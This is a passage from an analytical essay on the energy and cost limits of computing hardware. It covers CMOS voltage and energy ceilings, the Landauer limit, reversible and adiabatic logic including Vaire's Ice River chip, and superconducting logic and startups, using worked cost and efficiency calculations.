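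Stacking transistors offers a larger one-time improvement. The two transistors of a CMOS pair now sit side by side, but chipmakers are developing a design that puts one on top of the other, so that an inverter takes up little more area than a single transistor. Stacking requires more manufacturing steps, but if it doubled density and raised the wafer price by half, the cost per transistor would still fall by a quarter.

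Three-dimensional packaging, which stacks or tightly joins finished chips, shortens the wires but does not make the silicon itself cheaper. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collect, moving one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, sending it off the chip takes 1 to 10, and reading it from ordinary main memory takes about 5. Putting memory directly on top of the processor could save much of this energy if the cooling system can remove the heat from the middle of the stack.

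### Why the supply voltage stopped falling

Switching a transistor takes about CV² of energy, so lowering the supply voltage would save more than any of these changes. For decades, chipmakers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistor. They have lowered it little since the mid-2000s because of how electrons behave in a switched-off transistor.

The gate holds back the current by creating an energy barrier, but some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross it. At temperature T, the share of electrons with more energy than a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). Raising the gate voltage by V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so the current grows in proportion to e^(qV/kT). To multiply the current by ten, the exponent must rise by ln 10, which requires a voltage change of

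ΔV = (kT/q) ln 10 = 0.0259 volts × 2.303 ≈ 60 millivolts at 300 kelvin.

This is the limit of 60 millivolts per decade, where a decade means a factor of ten in current. The limit rises to 74 millivolts at 100°C and would fall to about 15 millivolts at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but refrigeration would add to the cost. Apart from temperature, the formula contains only physical constants, so changing the semiconductor does not lower the limit.

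A chip needs a large gap between the on and off currents because billions of transistors leak at once. Ho and colleagues cite an argument that a practical processor needs at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps the leakage acceptably low and 0.3 delivers enough current. If every 60 millivolts changes the current tenfold, 0.2 volts reduces it by a factor of about 2,000. Today's processors run at roughly 0.7 volts, so lowering this to 0.5 would roughly halve the switching energy. Engineers could go further by making transistors turn on at a lower gate voltage, but each 60-millivolt reduction would multiply the leakage by ten.

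Circuits can work at lower voltages if they run more slowly. One study cited by Ho and colleagues found that a 16-bit multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, where switching takes a twelfth of the energy it takes at 0.7 volts. Below that, each operation takes so long that the extra energy lost to leakage exceeds the energy saved on switching. The theoretical minimum voltage is 36 millivolts, at which a transistor's on current would be only about four times its off current.

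Running chips slowly is expensive when hardware makes up most of the cost of computing. Suppose a low-voltage chip used a tenth of the energy per operation and ran at a tenth of the speed. Its owner would need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. If electricity made up 4 percent of the original cost and hardware the rest, the total would rise almost tenfold. Low voltages will become attractive only if chips become much cheaper.

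### An energy ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated how far the energy efficiency of conventional chips could rise if engineers pushed every part of the design to its limit. Their model covers digital circuits that discard the energy of each switch as heat. The energy of one floating-point operation is

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy of switching transistors, where Q is the energy per switch in joules and N is the number of switches per operation. The second is the energy of charging wires, where C is the capacitance per meter, L is the average wire length and V is the supply voltage. The model assumes one wire for each switch.

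The estimate for Q starts from the Landauer limit and adds one to two orders of magnitude so that thermal noise does not corrupt the result. The range is 0.03 to 1 attojoule, compared with 30 to 50 attojoules for a present-day transistor. The low end seems too optimistic because, at about 7 kT, thermal noise would overcome the barrier roughly once in 1,400 attempts.

Ho and colleagues estimate N by counting the transistors in a 4-bit multiplier. Its 16 AND gates have 6 transistors each, its 8 full adders have 28 and its 4 half adders have 12, for a total of 368. They round this down to 300 to allow for a tighter layout and assume that about one transistor in ten switches during an operation, which gives an N of 30. Real chips need far more circuitry around the multiplier. By their count, the H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation per clock cycle. This is almost twice the figure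 of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who also count the operations the chip skips because they involve a zero. Ho and colleagues therefore let N range from 30 to 3,000.

The wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimeter since at least 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and better insulators could lower the capacitance by at most a factor of about four. Ho and colleagues infer that the H100 has about 240 nanometers of wire for each transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging that length takes about 24 attojoules, nearly as much as charging the transistor. For the ideal chip, they allow up to a tenfold reduction in capacitance, wires 12.5 to 190 nanometers long and a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

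The model leaves out leakage because FinFETs can leak so little that 80 billion of them would lose only about 0.01 watts in total. At the 10 nanoamperes per transistor reported for older designs, the same number would lose about 520 watts, three quarters of what an H100 draws. However, designers of fast processors often choose transistors that leak more in exchange for more current, and leakage would also matter at the lowest voltages in the model's range.

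With every input at the middle of its range, 300 switches use about 52 attojoules and 300 wires about 55, which allows 9e15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times. Their central estimate is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule, which is lower than the midpoint calculation because a high value for either term is enough to make the total energy large. They assume that energy grows with the square of precision, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of this, or 2.9e14 per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4e12 at its peak, about 200 times less. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency can still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

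The table applies their ceiling to newer chips, at equal precision. Nvidia gives Rubin's performance for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips, so the last row counts all of the site's power. The chip alone must be closer to the ceiling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026) concludes that Nvidia estimated these figures rather than measuring them.

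| Chip | Distance at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, chip power | 210× | 410× | none |
| B300, chip power | 160× | 330× | 440× |
| Rubin, site power | 180× | 170× | 340× |

From the H100 to the B300, energy efficiency at 16 bits rose by only about 26 percent. The gap is larger at 4 bits because real chips gain less from low precision than in the model. A B300 performs six times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, rather than sixteen times, because control circuits and data movement do not shrink as fast as multipliers. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, closing a 160-fold gap would take about 20 years.

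The ceiling also leaves out main memory, which makes it optimistic for a complete system. At 5 picojoules a bit, fetching one 4-bit number from memory takes as much energy as 94,000 operations at the ceiling. A B300 can read 8 terabytes a second from its memory, which at that energy per bit would take 320 of its 1,400 watts. If the rest of the chip became 200 times more efficient and the memory did not improve, total energy use would fall only about fourfold. Getting near the ceiling would require memory access that uses much less energy, or programs that reuse each number many more times.

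Even so, the energy limit leaves room for large price cuts. Electricity made up 4 percent of the H100's total costs in 2023, so if everything else became free, computation would be 25 times cheaper. Using 200 times less electricity as well would make it about 5,000 times cheaper, or between 1,250 and 25,000 times cheaper over the range Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give. They put the brain's cost-efficiency five orders of magnitude away, so at constant electricity prices conventional transistors would fall short of it even if chips were free. Hardware cost is likely to be the tighter constraint long before transistors reach the energy limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of at least a hundredfold gain within 20 years at 48 percent, and of at least a thousandfold gain at 8 percent.

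### How far away the Landauer limit is

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, estimates how efficient computing could become beyond CMOS. The Landauer limit allows about 3e20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it must discard 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3e19 operations per joule. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's 1e13, and conventional chips could deliver two of those orders.

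The starting point is slightly too high. A B300 performs 1e13 operations per joule only at 4 bits. At 8 bits it performs 3.6e12, so the gap on Forethought's assumptions is closer to seven orders of magnitude. The allowance for intermediate steps is a bigger problem. In ordinary logic, every gate overwrites its previous output, so the circuit erases information throughout the calculation, not just at the end.

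A common 8-bit floating-point format has 4 significant binary digits, so its multiplier is essentially the 4-bit circuit described above. With five gates in each full adder and two in each half adder, that multiplier has 16 + 40 + 8 = 64 gates, not counting the circuits for exponents and for adding up results. A multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers has 320. If each gate discards about one bit, the operation erases 6 to 32 times as many bits as Forethought assumes, and the gap shrinks to between 5.4 and 6.1 orders of magnitude.

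The need for reliability removes another two orders of magnitude. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for error-free switching at 100 kT, about 140 times the Landauer limit. At that energy per gate, the best possible multiplier would be 2,000 to 9,000 times as efficient as a B300, not counting wires. Gates whose output stays the same would save some energy, while wires and control circuits would use more. Ordinary logic can therefore probably become three to four orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought's six orders of magnitude would require reversible logic, in which circuits undo their intermediate steps instead of erasing them.

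### New materials and new switches

Several proposed devices could replace the silicon transistor while leaving the rest of digital design unchanged. The most developed use carbon nanotubes (rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometer across) or semiconductors a few atoms thick. The gate can control the current in such a thin channel at lengths where silicon would leak, so these materials could let transistors continue to shrink. Electrons still have to cross a thermal barrier, so the limit of 60 millivolts per decade also applies to these transistors.

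Researchers at Stanford built a simple computer from 178 carbon nanotube transistors in 2013, and a team at MIT built a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 in 2019. About a third of nanotubes naturally grow as metals, which a gate can't switch off, so manufacturers have to remove them or design around them.

Processors made from two-dimensional semiconductors arrived in 2025. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulfide, a material three atoms thick. It ran at kilohertz speeds, added numbers one bit at a time, and used only one of the two kinds of transistor that CMOS needs. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University made the other kind from tungsten diselenide and built a computer with about 2,000 transistors that ran at up to 25 kilohertz. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors and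 ran at 740 kilohertz. An H100 has about 70,000 times the clock speed of the Pennsylvania State computer, and a Rubin has more than 50 million times as many transistors as the Fudan processor.

Tunnel transistors can beat the 60-millivolt limit. Their electrons cross a thin barrier by quantum tunneling instead of climbing over it, and the gate voltage determines whether energy levels are available on the other side. The current can therefore rise more steeply than it could if the electrons needed heat to get over the barrier. The tungsten diselenide and tin diselenide device that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite works this way. But few electrons get through, so tunnel transistors usually carry less current and switch more slowly than silicon ones.

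Negative-capacitance transistors keep the ordinary barrier and add to the gate a layer of ferroelectric material, which has a built-in electric polarization. Under the right conditions, the layer amplifies the voltage that reaches the channel, so a smaller voltage change at the gate has the effect of a larger one. Researchers still dispute whether the amplification persists at the speed of a real processor.

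Spin devices store a bit in the direction of a magnet, which doesn't change when the power goes off. The best-known recent proposal, from researchers at Intel and the University of California, Berkeley, switches the magnet with an electric field. In 2018 they projected that a scaled-down device would use 10 to 30 times less switching energy than advanced CMOS, with a fifth of the voltage and five times the logic density. They had not measured these gains in a working processor.

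Dmitri Nikonov and Ian Young of Intel compared such proposals by calculating the area, delay and energy of the same standard circuits built from each device. In *Benchmarking of Beyond-CMOS Exploratory Devices for Logic Integrated Circuits* (2015), they found tunnel transistors to be the leading low-power option. Magnets took less energy to switch with electric fields than with currents, but they turned slowly. Chenyun Pan and Azad Naeemi extended the comparison in 2017 and found that spin devices could outperform CMOS in circuits modeled on neural networks, though not in ordinary logic.

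Low energy use improves a device's benchmark results, but buyers of AI hardware would benefit more from density. Electricity is such a small part of their costs that a slower switch could easily require extra chips costing more than the energy it saved. If the fivefold density projected for the spin device came without a loss of speed, one accelerator could do the work of several, and its owner would save on packaging and servers as well as silicon. None of the 2025 processors offers this advantage yet, because their transistors are much larger than those in commercial silicon chips.

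## Reversible and superconducting logic

An ordinary chip turns the energy of every switch into heat. Reversible logic would return most of that energy to the power supply, and superconducting logic would use very little energy per switch. Both are therefore meant to reduce electricity costs, which made up about 4 percent of the cost of running an H100 in 2023. But reversible circuits run slowly and superconducting circuits take up a lot of space, so both tend to raise hardware costs, which are far larger.

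### Computing without erasing bits

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, which ordinary logic gates do all the time. If an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output alone does not determine which. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, argued that a computer doesn't have to erase anything along the way. As Works in Progress describes the idea, the computer records its steps as it works out the answer, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backward until its memory is back in its starting state, except for the copy.

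Each step must be reversible for this to work. An adder that turns 3 and 5 into 8 and discards the inputs is not reversible, because 2 and 6 also give 8. If it outputs 3 and 8 instead, it is reversible, since subtracting 3 from 8 recovers the 5. A standard building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and applying the gate again restores the 0.

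Running backward roughly doubles the number of steps, and the trace takes up memory. The copied answer also needs storage and will eventually be erased, but it is usually much smaller than the trace. For example, a 4-bit multiplier has about 64 gates that each discard roughly one bit, while its product has only 8 bits.

### Charging a wire slowly

Avoiding erasure saves little energy unless the circuit also moves its electric charge gradually. Each gate and wire in a chip acts as a capacitor of capacitance C, which the supply charges through a resistance R. In ordinary logic, the supply stays at a fixed voltage V, so it provides an energy of CV² when it delivers the charge CV. Half of this energy is stored on the capacitor, and the other half, CV²/2, heats the resistance, whatever the value of R. When the output goes low again, the stored half turns into heat too.

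Adiabatic charging replaces the fixed supply with one that rises gradually from zero to V over a time T. The current is then a steady CV/T. Since a current I produces heat at the rate I²R, the loss is

E = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV².

When a supply voltage rises steadily over a time T to charge a capacitance C through a resistance R, it loses less energy as heat than when it switches on abruptly. The loss is smaller by a factor of T/(2RC), provided T is much longer than RC, so a ramp lasting 20RC cuts it to a tenth. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply.

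The supply therefore also acts as the clock. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) simulates circuits in which a gate works out its result while the supply rises, holds it while the next gate reads it, returns the charge while the supply falls, and then waits. A chain of gates needs four such supplies, each a quarter of a cycle behind the last. A transistor must never turn on while there is a voltage across it, or turn off while current is flowing through it. Breaking either rule causes an energy loss that running the circuit more slowly does not reduce.

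Reversibility matters because the path by which charge can return to the supply depends on the bit that the charge represents. If the circuit has lost the information that determines the path, it has to dump the charge. In *RENESIS*, Thornton (2026) points out that erasing a bit in such a circuit therefore dissipates about CV², far more than the Landauer limit. He puts the switching energy of CMOS at about six orders of magnitude above that limit. For a single advanced transistor the gap is only about four orders of magnitude, but on either estimate reversible logic becomes useful long before switching energy approaches the Landauer limit.

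Real circuits also leak. Thornton writes the loss per cycle as

E(T) ≈ (RC/T) × CV² + E₀ + P × T,

where E₀ is the loss that does not depend on speed and P is the leakage power. Slowing down shrinks the first term but increases the last, so the total is lowest at T = CV√(R/P), and a slower circuit wastes energy.

The recovered energy must also be stored, usually in a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between a capacitor and a coil. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) shows that as the share of energy recovered approaches 100 percent, switching must become ever slower and the resonator ever better. Engineers rate resonators by a quality factor, and Łukowski and colleagues assume a value of 20 for coils mounted outside the chip. A resonator with that quality factor loses about 27 percent of its stored energy in each cycle.

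### Savings in simulation

Łukowski and colleagues compared adiabatic gates with ordinary ones in a 16-nanometer TSMC process. At 1 volt and 100 megahertz, the simplest gate used 5.2 times less energy than an ordinary inverter. AND and XOR gates used 3.7 and 3.6 times less. A small multiplier used 4.9 times less, but a 4-bit comparator, whose gates have more inputs, used only 2.1 times less. Charge became trapped inside these larger gates, and all the gates lost some charge because the transistors stopped conducting before the supply fell to zero. In a companion study, *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) found that an adder used up to 5.3 times less energy.

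The comparison overstates the advantage of adiabatic logic. Today's processors run at about 0.7 volts. An ordinary gate uses half as much energy at that voltage as at 1 volt, while the adiabatic gate's consumption hardly depends on the voltage. Łukowski and colleagues also assume that the ordinary gate switches in every cycle. An adiabatic gate switches in every cycle even if its result doesn't change, but an ordinary gate uses almost no energy when its output stays the same. If the ordinary inverter switched in one cycle out of ten, as Ho and colleagues assume, it would use about half as much energy as the adiabatic gate, even at 1 volt.

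The resonator's own consumption is counted separately. Łukowski and colleagues designed one that runs at 3 gigahertz and draws 1.34 milliwatts at 0.9 volts. It can drive up to 256 gates on each of its four outputs before the signal deteriorates noticeably. Divided among 1,024 gates, its consumption is about 440 attojoules per gate per cycle, roughly ten times the energy of switching one of today's transistors. A better design could no doubt lower this, but the fivefold saving at the gates does not yet mean a fivefold saving for a chip.

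Adiabatic gates are also larger. The simplest has 6 transistors, compared with 2 in an ordinary inverter, and most designs carry each signal on two wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite. Designers have few tools for such circuits. Thornton's software converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones and chooses among them by energy use. Its optional optimization steps cut the median energy by another 9 percent on test circuits not used in developing the software.

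### What Vaire Computing measured

Vaire Computing, founded in London in 2021, is the best-known company trying to sell reversible chips. Its senior scientist, Michael Frank, turned from AI to the physical limits of computing in the 1990s (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The company's first test chip, Ice River, was made with a 22-nanometer process and combines reversible logic with a resonator. Frank told Science News that no earlier chip had combined the two (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*).

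Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by the recovery factor, the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and a circuit with a factor of F recovers a share 1 − 1/F of the energy it uses. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, Ice River reached 1.77 (a saving of 44 percent) when the resonator drove a bank of capacitors and 1.41 (29 percent) when it drove an adder, with data moving at 500 megahertz. Science News likewise reports that the chip, tested in August 2025, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

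The adder result is more relevant than the capacitor result, since a bank of capacitors does not compute anything. The adder measurement includes the losses in the resonator, which Łukowski and colleagues leave out when they compare gates in simulation. However, Quantum Zeitgeist describes the baseline as a conventional driver that switches the voltage abruptly. If that driver powered the same reversible adder, the test shows how much energy the resonator saved, but not whether an ordinary adder with fewer transistors would have used even less. The measurement also leaves out memory and the movement of data across a large chip, because Ice River has little of either.

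Both results fell short of the simulations. Before the chip arrived, Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the company expected to recover half the energy. Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified the claim. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told Clarke that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimized. They intended the second chip to compete with ordinary chips on speed, power and area.

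By late 2026 Vaire had not announced results from that second chip, and its list of news, which runs to September 2026, contains articles and awards but no new measurements. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes Vaire's silicon as a proof of concept from a small company with seed funding, and t3n (2026) wrote in September that more demonstrators had to follow. *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. It also mentions theoretical estimates that reversible chips could become 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones; Ice River's adder achieved a factor of 1.41.

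### When a slower chip is cheaper

Earley explained the economics to von Hippel with an example. Halving the clock speed of an adiabatic chip cuts its power to a quarter. The owner must then buy twice as many chips to get the same amount of computation, but pays half as much for electricity.

Let e be the energy share at full speed and s the factor by which the chip slows down. As with low-voltage chips, the cost of hardware, buildings and staff per operation rises by a factor of s, while the energy per operation falls by the same factor. Relative to the original cost, the new cost is

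(1 − e) × s + e/s.

At half speed, the cost is 2 − 1.5e times the original, where e is energy's share of the original cost. Slowing down this much saves money only if e is greater than two thirds. At a tenth of the speed, e must be more than about 91 percent. No slowdown saves money unless e is above one half.

| Energy share at full speed | Cost at half speed | Cost at a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
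| 4% (H100, 2023) | 1.94 | 9.6 |
| 25% (B300 at a price without Nvidia's margin) | 1.63 | 7.5 |
| 67% | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| 80% (all costs except electricity cut a hundredfold) | 0.80 | 2.1 |

Ice River's 500 megahertz clock is about 3.5 times slower than an H100's. If a reversible accelerator ran at that speed, but had the same price and did the same work per clock cycle as an H100, its hardware cost per operation would be about 3.5 times as high.

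The formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the owner must duplicate the entire accelerator. The bare silicon in an H100 costs about $250, roughly 1 percent of the chip's selling price. A designer could put twice as much silicon in one package, run it at half speed and keep the same amount of memory, so that only the silicon cost doubles. If silicon is 1 percent of the total cost and energy 4 percent, halving the energy cost brings the new total to 0.95 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.99. The owner saves 1 percent, provided that the larger package costs no more. Half speed gives the lowest cost on these numbers.

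Proponents also argue that cooler chips can sit closer together. Vaire accepts slightly more silicon area and a lower top speed so that it can stack circuits in three dimensions, but the owner still pays for every layer. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing in more chips compensates for their slowness but increases the cost.

None of this applies to techniques that save energy without slowing the clock. *Resonant Energy Recycling SRAM Architecture* (2020) describes a 28-nanometer test chip in which coils recycle some of the charge that ordinary memory would waste. Its memory used 20 to 30 percent less power than the conventional version at clock speeds from 200 megahertz to 1 gigahertz, and took up only 2 percent more silicon. If a whole accelerator could save a quarter of its energy this way, the cost of computation would fall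 by 1 percent where energy makes up 4 percent of that cost. The slower chip saves the same amount but needs twice as much silicon.

### Josephson junctions and single pulses

The switches in superconducting logic are faster than transistors and use less energy. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Niobium, the usual material for superconducting circuits, does so below about 9 kelvin, and designers generally run it near 4 kelvin (−269°C), the temperature of liquid helium.

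The switch in superconducting logic is a Josephson junction, two pieces of superconductor separated by an insulating layer about a nanometer thick. Electrons tunnel through the layer in pairs, so a small current can flow without any voltage. Above a critical current, a voltage appears. Superconducting qubits, used in one type of quantum computer, contain the same junctions but run far colder.

Logic circuits place these junctions in superconducting loops. The magnetic flux through each loop must be a whole number of flux quanta. One flux quantum, Φ₀, equals h/2q, or 2.07e-15 webers, where h is Planck's constant and q is the charge of an electron. When the current through a junction briefly exceeds the critical value, one flux quantum crosses the junction and produces a voltage pulse. The pulse's voltage multiplied by its duration always equals Φ₀, so a pulse of 1 millivolt lasts about 2 picoseconds.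 In single-flux-quantum logic, a pulse during a clock period represents 1 and no pulse represents 0.

The energy of a switch is about the critical current times the flux quantum. For a typical current of 100 microamperes, this is

E ≈ 10⁻⁴ × 2.07e-15 ≈ 2e-19 joules, or 0.2 attojoules.

Switching a transistor takes about 150 to 250 times as much energy as switching a superconducting junction. Superconducting wires can also carry pulses over long distances with little loss, unlike the wires in an ordinary chip. But smaller junctions would not save much more energy, because the energy per switch depends on thermal noise, not on the manufacturing process, according to *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024). If a designer lowers the critical current too far, thermal noise causes random pulses.

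### Cooling and the net gain

The heat from a cold circuit has to travel uphill to room temperature. Thermodynamics sets the least work that a refrigerator needs for each unit of heat it removes. For a circuit at 4 kelvin in a room at 300 kelvin, this minimum cooling overhead is

(300 − 4)/4 = 74 watts per watt.

Real refrigerators need several times more power than a perfect one. Large helium plants, such as those at particle accelerators, draw more than 200 watts for each watt of heat they remove at about this temperature, and small laboratory coolers draw several thousand. For a large computing site, 300 watts per watt is a reasonable value. At that ratio, a single-flux-quantum switch uses 60 attojoules including cooling, which is more than a transistor uses. With a perfect refrigerator, it would use 15 attojoules.

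*Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) gives a similar result for a complete design. Its superconducting neuron, a circuit that imitates a nerve cell, performs 93,184 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, not counting cooling. Tianjic, a chip made of ordinary transistors, performs 649 billion. Dividing by overheads of 300 for the neuron and 1.37 for Tianjic leaves 311 billion and 474 billion, so Tianjic is more efficient. The neuron would be more efficient only if its cooling overhead were below about 200. The paper calls 300 a deliberately unfavorable assumption, but other differences favor the neuron: Tianjic is made with an old 28-nanometer process and uses 8-bit numbers, while the neuron uses 4 or 5 bits. A version of the neuron with more efficient power-supply circuits is projected to reach almost 9,000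 billion after cooling, 19 times Tianjic's figure.

Adiabatic superconducting circuits are much more likely to achieve a net energy saving. The leading type, the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, represents a bit by the direction of a current in a small loop. A slowly rising supply current changes the loop from having one stable state to having two, and a weak input signal determines which one it settles into. Because the change is gradual, no junction has to switch abruptly and release a full pulse of energy. These circuits also use less energy when they run more slowly, but they can run at several gigahertz, a higher clock rate than an H100's.

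*Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites two results from Nobuyuki Yoshikawa's group in Japan. In 2013 the group measured a loss of 10 zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is a thousandth of an attojoule), and in 2019 it reported an 8-bit adder that lost 24 kT per junction, or about 1.4 zeptojoules at liquid-helium temperature. These figures exclude the energy used for cooling, which the table adds. For comparison, a transistor at room temperature uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch.

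| Cold device | Without cooling | Overhead of 74 | Overhead of 300 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-flux-quantum junction | 0.2 aJ | 15 aJ | 60 aJ | Calculated |
| Adiabatic circuit, 2013 | 0.01 aJ | 0.7 aJ | 3 aJ | Measured |
| Adiabatic adder, per junction, 2019 | 0.0014 aJ | 0.1 aJ | 0.4 aJ | Reported for a test circuit |
| Memory bit, 2026 | 0.0002 aJ | 0.015 aJ | 0.06 aJ | Estimated |

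With a cooling overhead of 300 included, the 2013 circuit uses 10 to 17 times less energy than a transistor, and the adder uses roughly 70 to 120 times less. These gains are for individual devices and do not include memory or the electronics that connect the cold circuit to the outside. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing, reports that cooling and support electronics typically draw between tens of watts and several kilowatts, far more than the junctions. Superconducting circuits send signals of a few millivolts while ordinary chips use around a volt, so every connection between the two needs amplification.

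The memory bit in the last row comes from research that Amir (2026) described in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*. It stores information in a single superconducting vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, and flipping it takes an estimated five times the Landauer limit. The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4 kelvin it is 75 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel that advantage, so each flip would take five times the room-temperature limit in total. With a cooling overhead of 300, it would take about 20 times that limit. Amir notes that cooling greatly reduces the claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips, and dividing by 300 leaves an advantage of about 3,000 times. The energy estimate covers only flipping the bit, but a working memory also has to select the right bit, read it and send the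 result.

### Size, memory and wafer cost

Superconducting circuits are large because their loops must be able to hold a flux quantum, Φ₀. This requires an inductance of about Φ₀ divided by the critical current, or 20 picohenries for a critical current of 100 microamperes. Ordinary superconducting wire has an inductance of roughly 1 picohenry per micrometer, so the loop needs about 20 micrometers of wire. A square loop of that length covers 25 square micrometers, about a thousand times the area of a memory cell in a modern processor.

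At that size, matching the 288 gigabytes of a B300's main memory would take about 58 square meters of circuits, or some 800 wafers. Designers therefore plan to keep the main memory in conventional chips, outside the coldest part of the machine. This limits the saving, since reading that memory at full speed takes nearly a quarter of a B300's power.

Other devices can be smaller. *Attojoule superconducting thermal logic and memories* (2024), from Delft University of Technology, describes a switch in which a heater turns a superconducting channel on and off. Each switch covers about 0.01 square micrometers, so about 100 million would fit on a square millimeter if wiring took up no space, which is about the transistor density of an H100. The switch uses attojoules, but the complete gates and memory cells tested used a few femtojoules per operation. With a cooling overhead of 300, that becomes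 about a picojoule, enough for an ordinary chip to do a whole low-precision multiplication. The researchers designed the switch for quantum computers and sensors that have to be cold anyway.

Low density also makes the hardware expensive. By 2017, researchers had built test circuits with about 800,000 Josephson junctions at a density of 1.3 million per square centimeter. An H100 has nearly 10 billion transistors per square centimeter. If a superconducting wafer cost $3,000, as a 28-nanometer wafer did in 2014, it would hold about 900 million junctions. A billion junctions would therefore cost more than $3,000, compared with $1.10 to $1.30 for a billion transistors at 3 nanometers. At 30 gigahertz, each device would complete about 17 times as many cycles as one in an H100, but the cost per cycle would still be around 150 times as high. Superconducting logic would need a large increase in density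 to match the silicon cost of transistors.

### What the developers project

The Belgian research center imec is trying to make superconducting circuits denser by building them with standard chipmaking tools on 300-millimeter wafers. It uses niobium titanium nitride. A narrow wire of this material has a much higher inductance than one of ordinary niobium, so a shorter loop can hold a flux quantum. In 2024 Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, then at imec, projected that a processor of this kind would be a hundred times as energy efficient as the best existing chips and that a data center's worth of computing could fit in the space of a shoebox.

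The argument for such a small machine is that the refrigerator cools the entire system, so the chips can sit very close together and exchange data over short superconducting wires. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* models this kind of system for training and running language models, starting from the properties of single devices. Its results come from modeling, and the paper acknowledges that good devices alone do not show how well a full system will perform.

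Snowcap Compute, a startup whose founding team includes both Herrs, announced $23 million of funding in June 2025. It projected 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, cooling included, and planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026. If energy is 4 percent of the cost of computing, a buyer would hardly notice whether efficiency rose 25-fold or a hundredfold, because either gain would save just under 4 percent if the hardware cost the same. Faster circuits and data exchange could matter much more, because finishing each job sooner reduces the amount of hardware needed.

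Great Sky, founded by former researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses superconducting chips that contain analog neurons and do not perform floating-point operations. Each neuron adds up incoming signals as currents in superconducting loops. When the current passes a threshold, the neuron sends light to the neurons it connects to, which have detectors sensitive to single photons. Light can reach many neurons without charging long wires.

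An infrared photon carries about 0.17 attojoules. If 1 percent of the light source's energy, an illustrative figure, reached a detector as photons, each single-photon signal would require 17 attojoules, or about 5 femtojoules with a cooling overhead of 300. Tianjic uses 1.5 picojoules per synaptic operation, 300 times as much. But Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that an analog multiplication and addition would use 1 to 100 femtojoules with ordinary transistors, which need no refrigerator.

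Great Sky emerged in March 2026 with $14 million of funding. *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (Jones, 2026) reports that it planned to begin delivering chips later that year. On December 1 it announced an agreement with imec. Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips* reports that the two will develop proof-of-concept chips combining superconducting circuits with commercial CMOS, and that imec has invested in the company. Great Sky had already sent several designs to be manufactured and demonstrated its technology on data from fusion experiments.

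Jones also reports Great Sky's claim that its device can process video more than a million times faster than conventional models on GPUs. If that speedup held at a comparable price and for useful models, the lower hardware cost per task would save far more money than any reduction in electricity use could. So far, the claim comes only from the company and covers one kind of task, and it compares a network built into the hardware with different models running on general-purpose chips.

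## Optical, analog and noise-based processors

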